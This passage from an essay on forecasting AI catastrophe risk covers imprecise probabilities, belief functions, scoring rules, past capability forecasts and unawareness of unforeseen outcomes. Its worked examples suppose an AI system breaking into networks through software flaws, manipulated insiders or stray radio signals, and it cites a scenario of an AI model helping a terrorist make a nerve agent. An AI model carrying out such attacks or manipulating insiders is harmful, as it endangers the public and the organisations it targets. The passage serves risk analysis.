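The model includes every starting credence *γ* strictly between 0 and 1 and caps *λ*, here at 2. The resulting probability approaches *k*/(*n* + 2) for the most pessimistic starting credences and (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 2) for the most optimistic.

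| Data | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0 | 1 |
| 3 successes in 10 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 30 successes in 100 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The width is 2/(*n* + 2), so the range narrows as the trials accumulate. Without the cap, the set would include forecasters too stubborn for any amount of data to move, and the range would never narrow. But the cap need not be 2. With a cap of 1, 3 successes in 10 give 0.27 to 0.36, and with a cap of 4, 0.21 to 0.50. Bradley thinks the choice of cap depends on how cautious a person is about drawing conclusions, and doubts that rationality requires a particular value.

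The model also applies only to exchangeable trials, meaning that shuffling the order of the results would not change your forecast. Ten attempts by one AI system to break into ten similar networks might qualify. If all ten failed, the probability of success on an eleventh attempt would range from 0 to 0.17. That range would not apply to next year's system, which may have abilities that this one lacks, or to networks with new defences. A forecaster also can't simply combine results from successive systems. When systems are improving, a success last month is better evidence about the future than a failure three years ago, so the order of the results matters.

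For a system that does not yet exist, *n* is zero, and the model returns the range from 0 to 1. A narrower range has to come from judgements about which older systems resemble the new one, how fast progress will be and what defenders will do. In their review *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) set aside cases in which people don't know the relevant outcomes or mechanisms. They say that neither a probability distribution nor a plausible range is meaningful in such cases. Some of the uncertainty about superintelligence is probably like this, and the range for H is not a measurement.

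Statisticians have a further reason to use imprecise probabilities when they have data but no prior information. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, discusses the false confidence theorem, which applies to methods that turn data into a precise, continuous probability distribution over an unknown quantity. For any probability below 1, however high, there are false hypotheses to which such a method will usually assign a higher probability. One example is the hypothesis that the quantity lies outside a tiny interval that in fact contains it. Martin argues that the problem also affects less contrived hypotheses. The theorem is about how a method performs over repeated data sets, so it is less relevant to a one-off forecast made mainly from judgement.

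### Belief functions and the half-seen die

Lohn proposes a related approach using belief functions in a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The statistician Arthur Dempster and the mathematician Glenn Shafer developed belief functions. Ordinary probability divides a total of 1 among individual outcomes. A belief function can also give some of the total to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them.

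For a question with two answers, this produces three numbers that add up to 1: certainty for (C), certainty against (N) and ignorance (I). The die with one visible star, two visible blanks and three hidden faces has the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The Belief in a star is C, or 1/6. The Plausibility of a star is everything except the evidence against it, C + I, or 4/6. Lohn calculates the probability of a star as C/(C + N), or 1/3.

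That formula leaves out ignorance, so very different triplets can produce the same probability. An expert who says 0.25 might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with a strong case against catastrophe, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with hardly any evidence either way. Lohn shows that even the 250-fold gap between the sceptical and concerned groups is compatible with equal Belief in catastrophe:

| Group | Certainty for | Certainty against | Ignorance | Probability |
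|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 |

With these triplets, the groups would disagree only about the case against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the groups for the extra numbers. Their stated reasons suggest they did disagree about the case for catastrophe. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

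Combining experts' answers is more difficult. Suppose expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. If both assign the rest to certainty against catastrophe and none to ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the matching parts gives 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.68 against. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, which comes from multiplying each expert's certainty for catastrophe by the other's certainty against it. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other two numbers by 0.71 so that they add up to 1. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

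| What the rest of each answer means | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty against | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty against | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |

Under Dempster's rule, two experts who say 15% and 20% produce a combined figure of about 4%, because each answer below 50% counts as separate evidence against catastrophe. This makes sense only if the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same papers, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which raises the matching parts of their answers to a power, multiplies them, and rescales the results. With equal weights and no ignorance, this gives the geometric mean of the odds, or about 17%. AI experts share much of their evidence, so 17% is usually the more sensible summary.

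Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules is an important shortcoming, that no rule is always best, and that some produce paradoxical results. Experts may also be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than probability because they have had less practice. Lohn's main purpose is to think and communicate more clearly about risk, and probability may still turn out to be the best tool.

The brief quotes Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and frequent critic of belief functions, as saying they offer a "rich language" for describing evidence. But Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, adds that the methods for combining evidence into a basis for decisions cannot use this richness, and that simpler methods rival them. Pearl interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim. For the die, Belief is 1/6, the chance of rolling the one face you know has a star. An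 engineer repairing a circuit, however, wants to know the probability that a component is faulty rather than the probability that the evidence proves it is.

Pearl also shows that belief functions cannot represent some simple states of knowledge, including the one about the two safeguards. Each of the four combinations of working and failing has a lower probability of 0, so none can receive any of the total by itself. But each safeguard has a 0.5 chance of working and a 0.5 chance of failing, so the belief function would have to give 0.5 to each of these four statements about a single safeguard. These would add up to 2, but the total must be 1. A credal set can represent the same knowledge.

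Other researchers defended belief functions. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* accepts Pearl's argument under its assumptions but questions whether those assumptions are always necessary. Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* notes that all the commentators acknowledged problems with using belief functions to guide decisions. One proposed remedy was to convert them into ordinary probabilities first, but it is then unclear what the extra detail had achieved. These criticisms barely weaken Lohn's advice to ask separately about the evidence for and against a catastrophe, but they count much more strongly against using the combined figures directly in a decision about the safety programme.

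## How accurate are forecasts of AI capabilities, and can ranges be scored?

Lohn's brief suggested that experts may judge ordinary probabilities better than Belief and Plausibility because they have had more practice with them. The target dates of a number of AI forecasts have now passed, so there is some record of how well experts do.

### Three years ahead

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the eightfold gap in extinction estimates described earlier. In it, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions, 38 of which have resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

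| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Suppose each figure is the forecast chance of a result at least as good as the one that occurred. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Over many questions, such a forecaster's figures would spread evenly between 0 and 100% and average 50%. If the four outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in a thousand sets of four, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. But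 the outcomes weren't independent, because the same advances in language models improved all of them. They are closer to one surprise than to four, so they are much weaker evidence of poor calibration than those odds suggest.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air.

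Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend formula.

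Participants' short-run accuracy did not show which camp to believe about catastrophe, because its correlations with their views on long-run risks were all close to zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest this is partly because the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If the camps expect much the same over the next few years, we can't learn much from those years about which camp is right.

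### Closer to the date

Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate in some areas. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of them were early in their careers and expected fast progress.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
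| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3 model soon raised two of the starting scores sharply, to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, so some respondents had higher scores to work from than the table shows. Even so, predicting FrontierMath to within a point was impressive.

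The same people did worse on effects outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Respondents who expected machines to outdo workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

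The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose estimates for AGI appeared earlier, has mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. In late 2025 its median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute) reports that a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a median forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the actual score at 94% by September 2026.

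### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives medians of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and another quarter said at least 50%.

The first solution came within a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The next day, the developers of the proof checker Lean declared full confidence in the proof, according to Slashdot's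 *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

Someone who gave 10% for 2027 may still prove to have forecast well, because LEAP's question depends on an announcement. It resolves "yes" only on credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI found a solution or substantially helped to find one. Clay's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute said in December that formal verification alone was not enough and that mathematicians must also understand the proof. LEAP's wording does not make clear whether the question requires the prize itself or only a statement from Clay that the problem is solved.

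Some forecasters allowed for the required delay between publishing a solution and winning the prize. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave a 2% chance of a prize by 2027, since that would have required a published solution before the end of 2025, but 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland suggests that the same requirement may have lowered other people's forecasts for 2030.

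The fine print cannot explain all of the forecasting error. Many LEAP forecasters who gave low probabilities doubted that current AI could do the mathematics at all, and wrote that these problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs. Todd, who gave 7% for 2027, admits expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The 17 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035, though their question also required peer-reviewed publication.

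### What the misses show

Most of the errors in forecasts of what AI could do underestimated the pace of progress. This is a good reason to take early dates more seriously, but it doesn't justify raising every capability forecast or supply a factor by which to multiply 0.10. The errors concern tasks with clear answers, on which developers can train their systems and measure the results. The event H in the worked example also depends on what defenders do, and the forecasts in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed erred in both directions on questions that weren't about benchmarks.

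A credal set built by collecting opinions can also include a mistake that the forecasters share. For the Olympiad, a range from the superforecasters' probability to the experts' would have been 0.023 to 0.086. That range appears to allow for uncertainty, but it would have been wrong because both groups thought the result very unlikely.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use past cases, such as the accident records of similar drivers. An astronomer estimating the chance of an asteroid strike can use a well-tested physical model. Without either, a forecaster has to rely on judgement. Forecasts of human extinction by AI rest on judgement because no past cases resemble it closely enough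 and nobody has a tested theory of how it would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good judgement on other questions doesn't show that these forecasts are reliable, because nobody can measure a forecaster's skill on unique or very rare events. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that such a probability doesn't qualify. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a range of estimates, including very low ones.

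The argument doesn't reject forecasting in general, and Narayanan himself co-wrote the LEAP paper. It also doesn't show that the risk is small. It seems strongest against a policy that depends on the exact figure, as the safety programme does when the best guess is 0.10 and the break-even point is 0.08. It is weaker against stating beliefs as numbers, because a government that drops the numbers must still act on somebody's judgement, and words such as "serious" or "remote" hide how far people disagree.

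The best evidence that such judgements contain real information comes from an older study of world politics. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) sorted 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into categories like those that intelligence analysts express in words, then replaced each probability with a single value for its category. Accuracy consistently fell, so the detail that a sceptic might call false precision had been improving the forecasts. The loss did not depend on a particular scoring rule or on the most extreme forecasts, and it was largest for the best forecasters.

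Rounding could change the funder's decision. If the scale from 0 to 1 is split into seven equal categories, the lowest runs from 0 to about 0.14, with a midpoint of 0.07. Rounding to that midpoint turns 0.10 into 0.07, and the funder no longer pays for the programme.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to H. The tournament's questions usually resolved within months, and forecasters answered many of them, so they could find out where they had gone wrong. Nobody has had that practice with systems much smarter than people. Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events. Whether rounding a forecast helps or harms depends on whether the finer distinctions carry information, and for H there are no results to check them against.

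Friedman and colleagues replaced one number with a cruder number, which is different from using a credal set. Someone who reports 0.02 to 0.30 is declining to choose a number within that range, and may have thought hard about both ends. The study is strong evidence against using vague words, but whether it is evidence against ranges depends on how one would score a range.

### Grading a single probability

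The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad result, the superforecasters' forecast of 0.023 scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 0.086 scored (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. A forecast of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. If AI had fallen short of gold, the two groups would have scored about 0.0005 and 0.007.

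A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters expect the best score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score qualifies. If you believe that an event has probability *p* and you report *r*, your expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when *r* = *p*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.10 expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 0.10 and 0.13 for reporting 0.30.

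A proper scoring rule cannot fix a badly worded question. The median expert's 10% forecast on the Millennium problems by 2027 will score 0.01 if LEAP's organisers decide the answer is no and 0.81 if they decide it is yes, even though the mathematics would be the same in both cases.

The rule also needs many questions to distinguish between forecasters on unlikely events, and an example helps quantify Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. If events like H occur 10% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.10 will score better than one who always says 0.02 by an average of 0.0064 per question. But that difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.048, so it takes about 225 independent questions for the average gap to be twice its standard error. The funder's decision depends on whether the probability is 0.10 or 0.02, and nobody has 225 resolved ten-year forecasts about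 advanced AI.

### Why a range is harder to grade

Suppose someone's credal set for H runs from 0.02 to 0.30, and they must report a single number. If they choose the number with the smallest worst-case expected Brier penalty, they will report 0.30, for which the worst case is 0.21. Reporting 0.10 would risk an expected penalty of 0.25, if the probability is 0.30. Their report is therefore the same as that of someone who is sure the probability is 0.30.

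*Forecasting with imprecise probabilities* (2012), by the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, proves that no rule giving a single real number as its score can reward honest reporting of ranges as the Brier score does for single probabilities. Suppose a rule keeps the Brier score for people who report one number and sets some other penalty for people who report a range. The cautious forecaster, whose honest range is 0.02 to 0.30, can limit the worst expected penalty to 0.21 by reporting 0.30. To make honesty more attractive, the rule must keep the expected penalty for reporting the range below 0.21 throughout that range, including when the probability is 0.30. But someone who is sure that the probability is 0.30 expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so, and would then do better by reporting the range instead. The rule therefore cannot reward both forecasters for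 honesty.

Seidenfeld and colleagues got around the obstacle by giving each forecast several scores instead of one, in a fixed order of priority. A later score matters only when the earlier ones tie, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. This method rewards honest ranges from forecasters who follow certain cautious decision rules. However, tournament organisers can't average these scores to rank forecasters, as they do with Brier scores.

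### Does accuracy favour a precise credence?

In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (2017), Miriam Schoenfield argues that if accuracy is all that matters in a belief, then on any plausible measure of accuracy, imprecise credences cannot be rationally required, and even permitting them is hard to justify. Schoenfield had earlier defended imprecise credences for people with limited reasoning power.

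One natural way to score a range is to average the Brier penalties of its two ends. Comparing the range 0.02 to 0.30 with its midpoint of 0.16 on this measure illustrates the argument.

| Belief about H | Penalty if H occurs | Penalty if H does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Range from 0.02 to 0.30 | 0.725 | 0.045 |
| Precise credence of 0.16 | 0.706 | 0.026 |

The precise credence is more accurate whatever happens. A different measure could penalize the range less, but that would create another problem. Whatever penalty the range gets if H occurs, some precise credence gets the same one. If that credence does at least as well as the range when H does not occur, the range has no advantage over it. If it does worse, the range is equally accurate when H occurs and more accurate when H does not. It would then be a mistake ever to hold that precise credence, even about a coin or a lottery whose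 chances are known to match it, which is very hard to believe.

The argument is good if rationality is only the pursuit of accuracy, but defenders of imprecision usually reject that premise. They think a belief should also fit the evidence, and an accidental gain in accuracy from picking 0.16 does not show that the evidence supported 0.16. Schoenfield accepts that if imprecise credences are sometimes rational, then rationality involves more than the pursuit of accuracy. Even after learning that some precise credence is at least as accurate as their range, someone still has no evidence for choosing one number over its neighbours.

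The philosopher Jason Konek tries to keep accuracy while making room for ranges. His *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (2023) starts from the bets a forecaster considers worth taking and counts two kinds of error: endorsing a bet that turns out badly, and failing to endorse one that turns out well. If a bet pays £100 when H occurs, a forecaster at 0.10 buys it below £10 and sells it above £10, while one with the range 0.02 to 0.30 does neither between £2 and £30. If H does occur, only the precise forecaster makes the first error by selling at £20, and only the imprecise forecaster makes the second by not buying at £5.

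Konek's rules average the two kinds of error, and different rules weight them differently. Konek aims to show that for every coherent imprecise belief, there is some rule under which no rival is better in every case. The paper makes progress towards this but doesn't complete it. Even if the project succeeds, it will only let each forecaster defend a range by their own standards. A funder comparing two forecasters needs one standard for both, and the choice of weights would often decide which forecaster scores better.

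### Getting an honest range

More recently, Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson, in *Scoring rules and calibration for imprecise probabilities* (2024), define good scores relative to the particular decision problem facing the forecast's user. They find that scoring well and being well calibrated, which coincide for precise forecasts, can be different goals for imprecise ones. A range could therefore suit the safety programme but be poorly suited to another decision about the same event.

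*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gets around the impossibility result by adding randomness to the scoring. The decision-maker first tells the forecaster how they might turn a range into a single number. In a simple version, they will draw a random weight, use it to average the two ends of the reported range, and apply the Brier score to the result. A range from 0.02 to 0.30 becomes 0.09 if the upper end gets a quarter of the weight, and 0.23 if it gets three-quarters. If the weight were fixed at a quarter, a forecaster could report just 0.09 and get the same score. When the weight is unknown, only the true ends give the right average every time, so a forecaster who misreports either end expects a worse score.

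This works if the forecaster is willing to treat the announced mixture as their own opinion once the weight has been drawn. Someone with an indeterminate belief might refuse, for the same reason they refused to average the members of the set. But the scheme requires much less of them than a permanent weighting would, and it is probably the most practical answer so far to the objection that nobody can pay people for honest ranges.

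### What 0.02 to 0.30 could be held to

A single outcome will not show that the range was wrong. If H occurs, the probabilities in the range receive Brier penalties from 0.49 to 0.96. If H does not occur, the penalties run from 0.0004 to 0.09. A precise forecast of 0.10 scores 0.81 if H occurs and 0.01 if it does not. Each score falls within the range's penalties for the same outcome, so we cannot rank the two forecasters from H alone.

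Over many forecasts, a probability range does rule out some outcomes. If someone gave a probability of 0.02 to 0.30 to each of 100 unrelated events, between 2 and 30 of them should occur, with a little room for luck. If 45 occurred, the ranges were too low. A forecaster who always says "0 to 1" can never fail this test, so forecasters who pass should also be compared on the width of their ranges, because narrower ranges give the funder more information.

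The best available way to check a forecast of H is to score forecasts of the events that come before it. The chances given earlier of passing next year's hacking test were 0.6 if H is going to occur and 0.15 if it is not. Combined with the range of 0.02 to 0.30 for H, they give a probability of between 0.16 and 0.285 that the model will pass. This is a much narrower range than the one for H, and it can be checked in a year. The same figures also determine in advance how the range for H should change after a pass or a failure, so a forecaster who still says "0.02 to 0.30" after seeing the result should explain why to the funder. A dozen such tests could be scored long before the ten years are up.

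## How should a forecast allow for possibilities nobody has thought of?

Next year's hacking test can cover only the kinds of attack its designers thought of. A system much smarter than they are may find others, and widening a range of probabilities does not allow for this. Suppose a forecaster can think of two ways for H to occur: an AI system exploits a software flaw, or it persuades an insider to help. The forecaster may be very unsure how likely each one is. But if the list of possibilities contains only these two routes and "no attack succeeds", every member of the credal set gives the three a total probability of 1, which leaves a probability of 0 for anything else.

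The forecaster's problem is unawareness, which means failing to conceive of some possible outcomes or conceiving of them only coarsely.

### Missing possibilities and coarse ones

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if the person could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. So people can be unaware of something because they lack the concepts or because it has slipped their mind. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, climate effects played no part in the decision, although they are now one of the best reasons for preferring hydropower to coal.

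Awareness can grow in two ways, which Steele and Stefánsson call expansion and refinement. Expansion adds a possibility that was missing, while refinement splits existing possibilities into finer ones. Suppose you are wondering what your local cinema is showing tonight, and have considered only thrillers and comedies. Your awareness expands if you realise that the film could be a drama, and is refined if you realise that the film is in French, which could be easy or hard to follow.

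A capability forecast can fail in either way. The forecaster above left out the route of reading secrets from the stray radio signals that a computer gives off. The list does include "The system persuades an insider", but that covers both a clerk who gives away one password and a director who hands over control of a power grid. The forecaster might have the right probability for persuasion and still be unable to say how much would be lost. The figure of 100 units for the loss from H is an average over versions of the event that nobody has described.

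### Adding "something else" to the list

An obvious remedy is to add "something else" to the list of possibilities. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis, and Abner Shimony was an early advocate of it in 1970. The forecaster has to give this hypothesis a probability, but nobody can work one out by examining its contents.

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base the probability of an unforeseen possibility on how often a person has missed things in the past. Suppose a security team reviews 20 serious break-ins and finds that 5 used a method that was not on its list at the time. The imprecise beta model described earlier, with a cap of 2, gives a chance of between 5/22 and 7/22 (about 0.23 to 0.32) that the next break-in will use an unlisted method. This range is reasonable if the next attacker resembles the previous ones. A much smarter attacker would probably use unlisted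 methods more often, but the record does not show how much more often.

The catch-all also needs a value. Suppose the best guess of 0.10 for H consists of 0.07 for the listed routes and 0.03 for everything else. The safety programme costs 4 units and halves the loss from the listed routes, which saves 3.5 units. Whether it is worth funding depends on its effect on attacks that nobody has described. If it also halves the losses from those attacks, the net gain is 1 unit, as before. If it has no effect on them, the funder loses 0.5 units. If it increases them by a tenth, perhaps by giving defenders false confidence, the funder loses 0.8 units. To break even, the programme must prevent a sixth of them.

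A more basic objection is that the catch-all may not make sense. Steele and Stefánsson worry in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that "every other way the world might be" means something only to someone who already grasps the full set of possibilities and can subtract the familiar ones. But they accept a more modest "subjective catch-all", which covers whatever a person suspects they have left out. This seems enough for a funder, who needs to allow for gaps in a particular plan rather than for everything that could happen.

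People often value options whose contents they can't describe, as when someone goes to a film festival hoping to discover a genre they have never heard of. Steele and Stefánsson apply the same reasoning to cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which nobody has tried on the scale needed. A government could judge that the foreseeable effects are good on average and still refuse, because it expects the unforeseen ones to be worse. Refusing is consistent with maximising expected value as long as the calculation includes the catch-all. In Karni and Vierø's (2016) formal version, a person has beliefs about the chance of discovering unknown consequences and assigns those consequences a utility, even though they may not exist. The theory derives these beliefs and utilities from the person's choices, so an undecided funder can't use it to work out which ones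 to adopt.

### Keeping the old odds

When someone does think of a new possibility, its probability has to come from the possibilities already on the list. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover this, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities that were there from the start. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for the missing case, which they called reverse Bayesianism. In Karni and Vierø (2013), *Reverse Bayesianism*, the new possibility takes probability from all the old ones in proportion, so the ratio between any two old possibilities stays the same:

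*P*(A)/*P*(B) = *P*⁺(A)/*P*⁺(B),

where *P* is the person's probability function before the discovery and *P*⁺ the one after it.

Karni and Vierø build the list of possibilities from the actions a person can take and their possible results. Each state of the world specifies the result of every action. If a funder has two defences to choose from, and an attack can either fail or succeed, there are 2² = 4 states. If the funder learns of a third result, such as an attack that succeeds without anyone noticing, there are 3² = 9 states. If the funder instead learns of a third defence, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two.

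The rule follows from a condition that resembles Savage's sure-thing principle. If two options differ only in states that a person already knew about, discovering new states should not change which option they prefer. Karni and Vierø prove that anyone who meets this condition, keeps the same attitude to known risks and satisfies the usual axioms before and after the discovery must keep the old ratios. The theorem does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Karni and Vierø reply that the Bayesian model does not determine a person's initial probabilities either. Savage derived those from the person's preferences, and they would derive the probability of a new possibility from the person's preferences after the discovery. This is a fair defence of the theory, but forecasters still have to find that probability themselves.

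Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 0.06 to H occurring through a software flaw, 0.04 to H occurring through an insider, and 0.90 to H not occurring. A colleague then points out that H could also occur through stray radio signals, and the forecaster gives this route 0.05. The radio route doesn't change how likely a software flaw is relative to an insider, so the forecaster multiplies each old probability by 0.95. The odds of a software flaw against an insider stay at 3 to 2, and the probability of H rises from 0.10 to 0.145.

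The same rule can be applied to each member of a credal set. If the new route has probability *r* and a member's previous probability for H was *p*, its new probability for H is *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*. With *p* between 0.02 and 0.30 and *r* between 0 and 0.2, the range for H becomes 0.02 to 0.44. If *r* could be anything up to 1, the range would be 0.02 to 1, and the forecast would be almost uninformative.

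### When a discovery should change the odds

Now suppose the colleague mentions a different capability, using AI to search new software for flaws so that developers can repair them before release. The forecaster, who had not thought of this, gives it a 0.5 chance of becoming standard practice. If it did, they would lower the probability of the software route from 0.06 to 0.01. The new probability for that route is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.035. The insider route stays at 0.04.

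| How H occurs | Before | After thinking of radio signals | After thinking of automated checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.06 | 0.057 | 0.035 |
| Insider | 0.04 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| Radio signals | not on the list | 0.05 | not on the list |
| H does not occur | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.925 |
| Total probability of H | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.075 |

The odds of a software flaw against an insider have fallen from 3:2 to 7:8, which breaks the rule. The probability of H has also fallen below the break-even point of 0.08, so the funder would no longer buy the programme. These changes don't seem irrational.

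Steele and Stefánsson use such cases to argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. In one, you see your partner entering your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they are planning your surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to their simply being warm friends. Similarly, when physicists first encountered special relativity, it changed their relative confidence in older claims about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

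Defenders can split the change into two steps. The forecaster first adds the new possibility while keeping the old ratios, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, because the forecaster has nothing more to learn from. In the software example, the forecaster got the idea that developers might use automated checking, but no evidence that they would.

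Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the theory so that a discovery can rule out some of the old states. But some discoveries only make a state less likely, as automated checking does with software attacks. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to related counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Roussos separates revising the list of possibilities from extending beliefs to the new list, and argues that we need a theory of the revision before we can state a rule for the extension.

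The ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same when the new possibility is irrelevant to how the old ones compare. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that this is close to true by definition. Forecasters can still usefully ask whether each discovery is irrelevant in this way, but they have to answer by judgement, and they can't answer for discoveries nobody has made yet.

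### Imagining catastrophes on purpose

Forecasters can also try to shorten the list of things they have missed. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose an organised way to do this, based on terrorism insurance. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. One is a car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, with the wind speed and direction specified. No such attack has happened. The version for AI has six steps:

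1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, setting out who does what, in what order and with what result.
2. Underwriters, whose job is to price risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for kinds of event that have already occurred.
4. The agency multiplies frequency by average loss for each kind of event, then adds up the results for observed and imagined events.
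5. The agency publishes the story and the estimates.
6. The agency writes a new story, and the process repeats.

In one sample story, a terrorist makes a nerve agent with the help of an AI model and exposes 5,000 New York subway passengers to it. The best stories include a point where someone could have prevented the disaster, because such stories also suggest what to do about it.

The underlying model sorts catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined and those known to God alone. Each new story moves an event from the last group to the imagined one. Suppose real incidents happen once every two years and cost 2 units each, for an expected loss of 1 unit a year. The underwriters give an imagined catastrophe a 1 in 100 chance per year and a loss of 100 units, which adds another unit and makes the total 2. An analyst who relies on history, and who had only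 a 0.2 chance of thinking of the catastrophe unaided, would on average estimate 1.2. In general, the shortfall is

(1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*,

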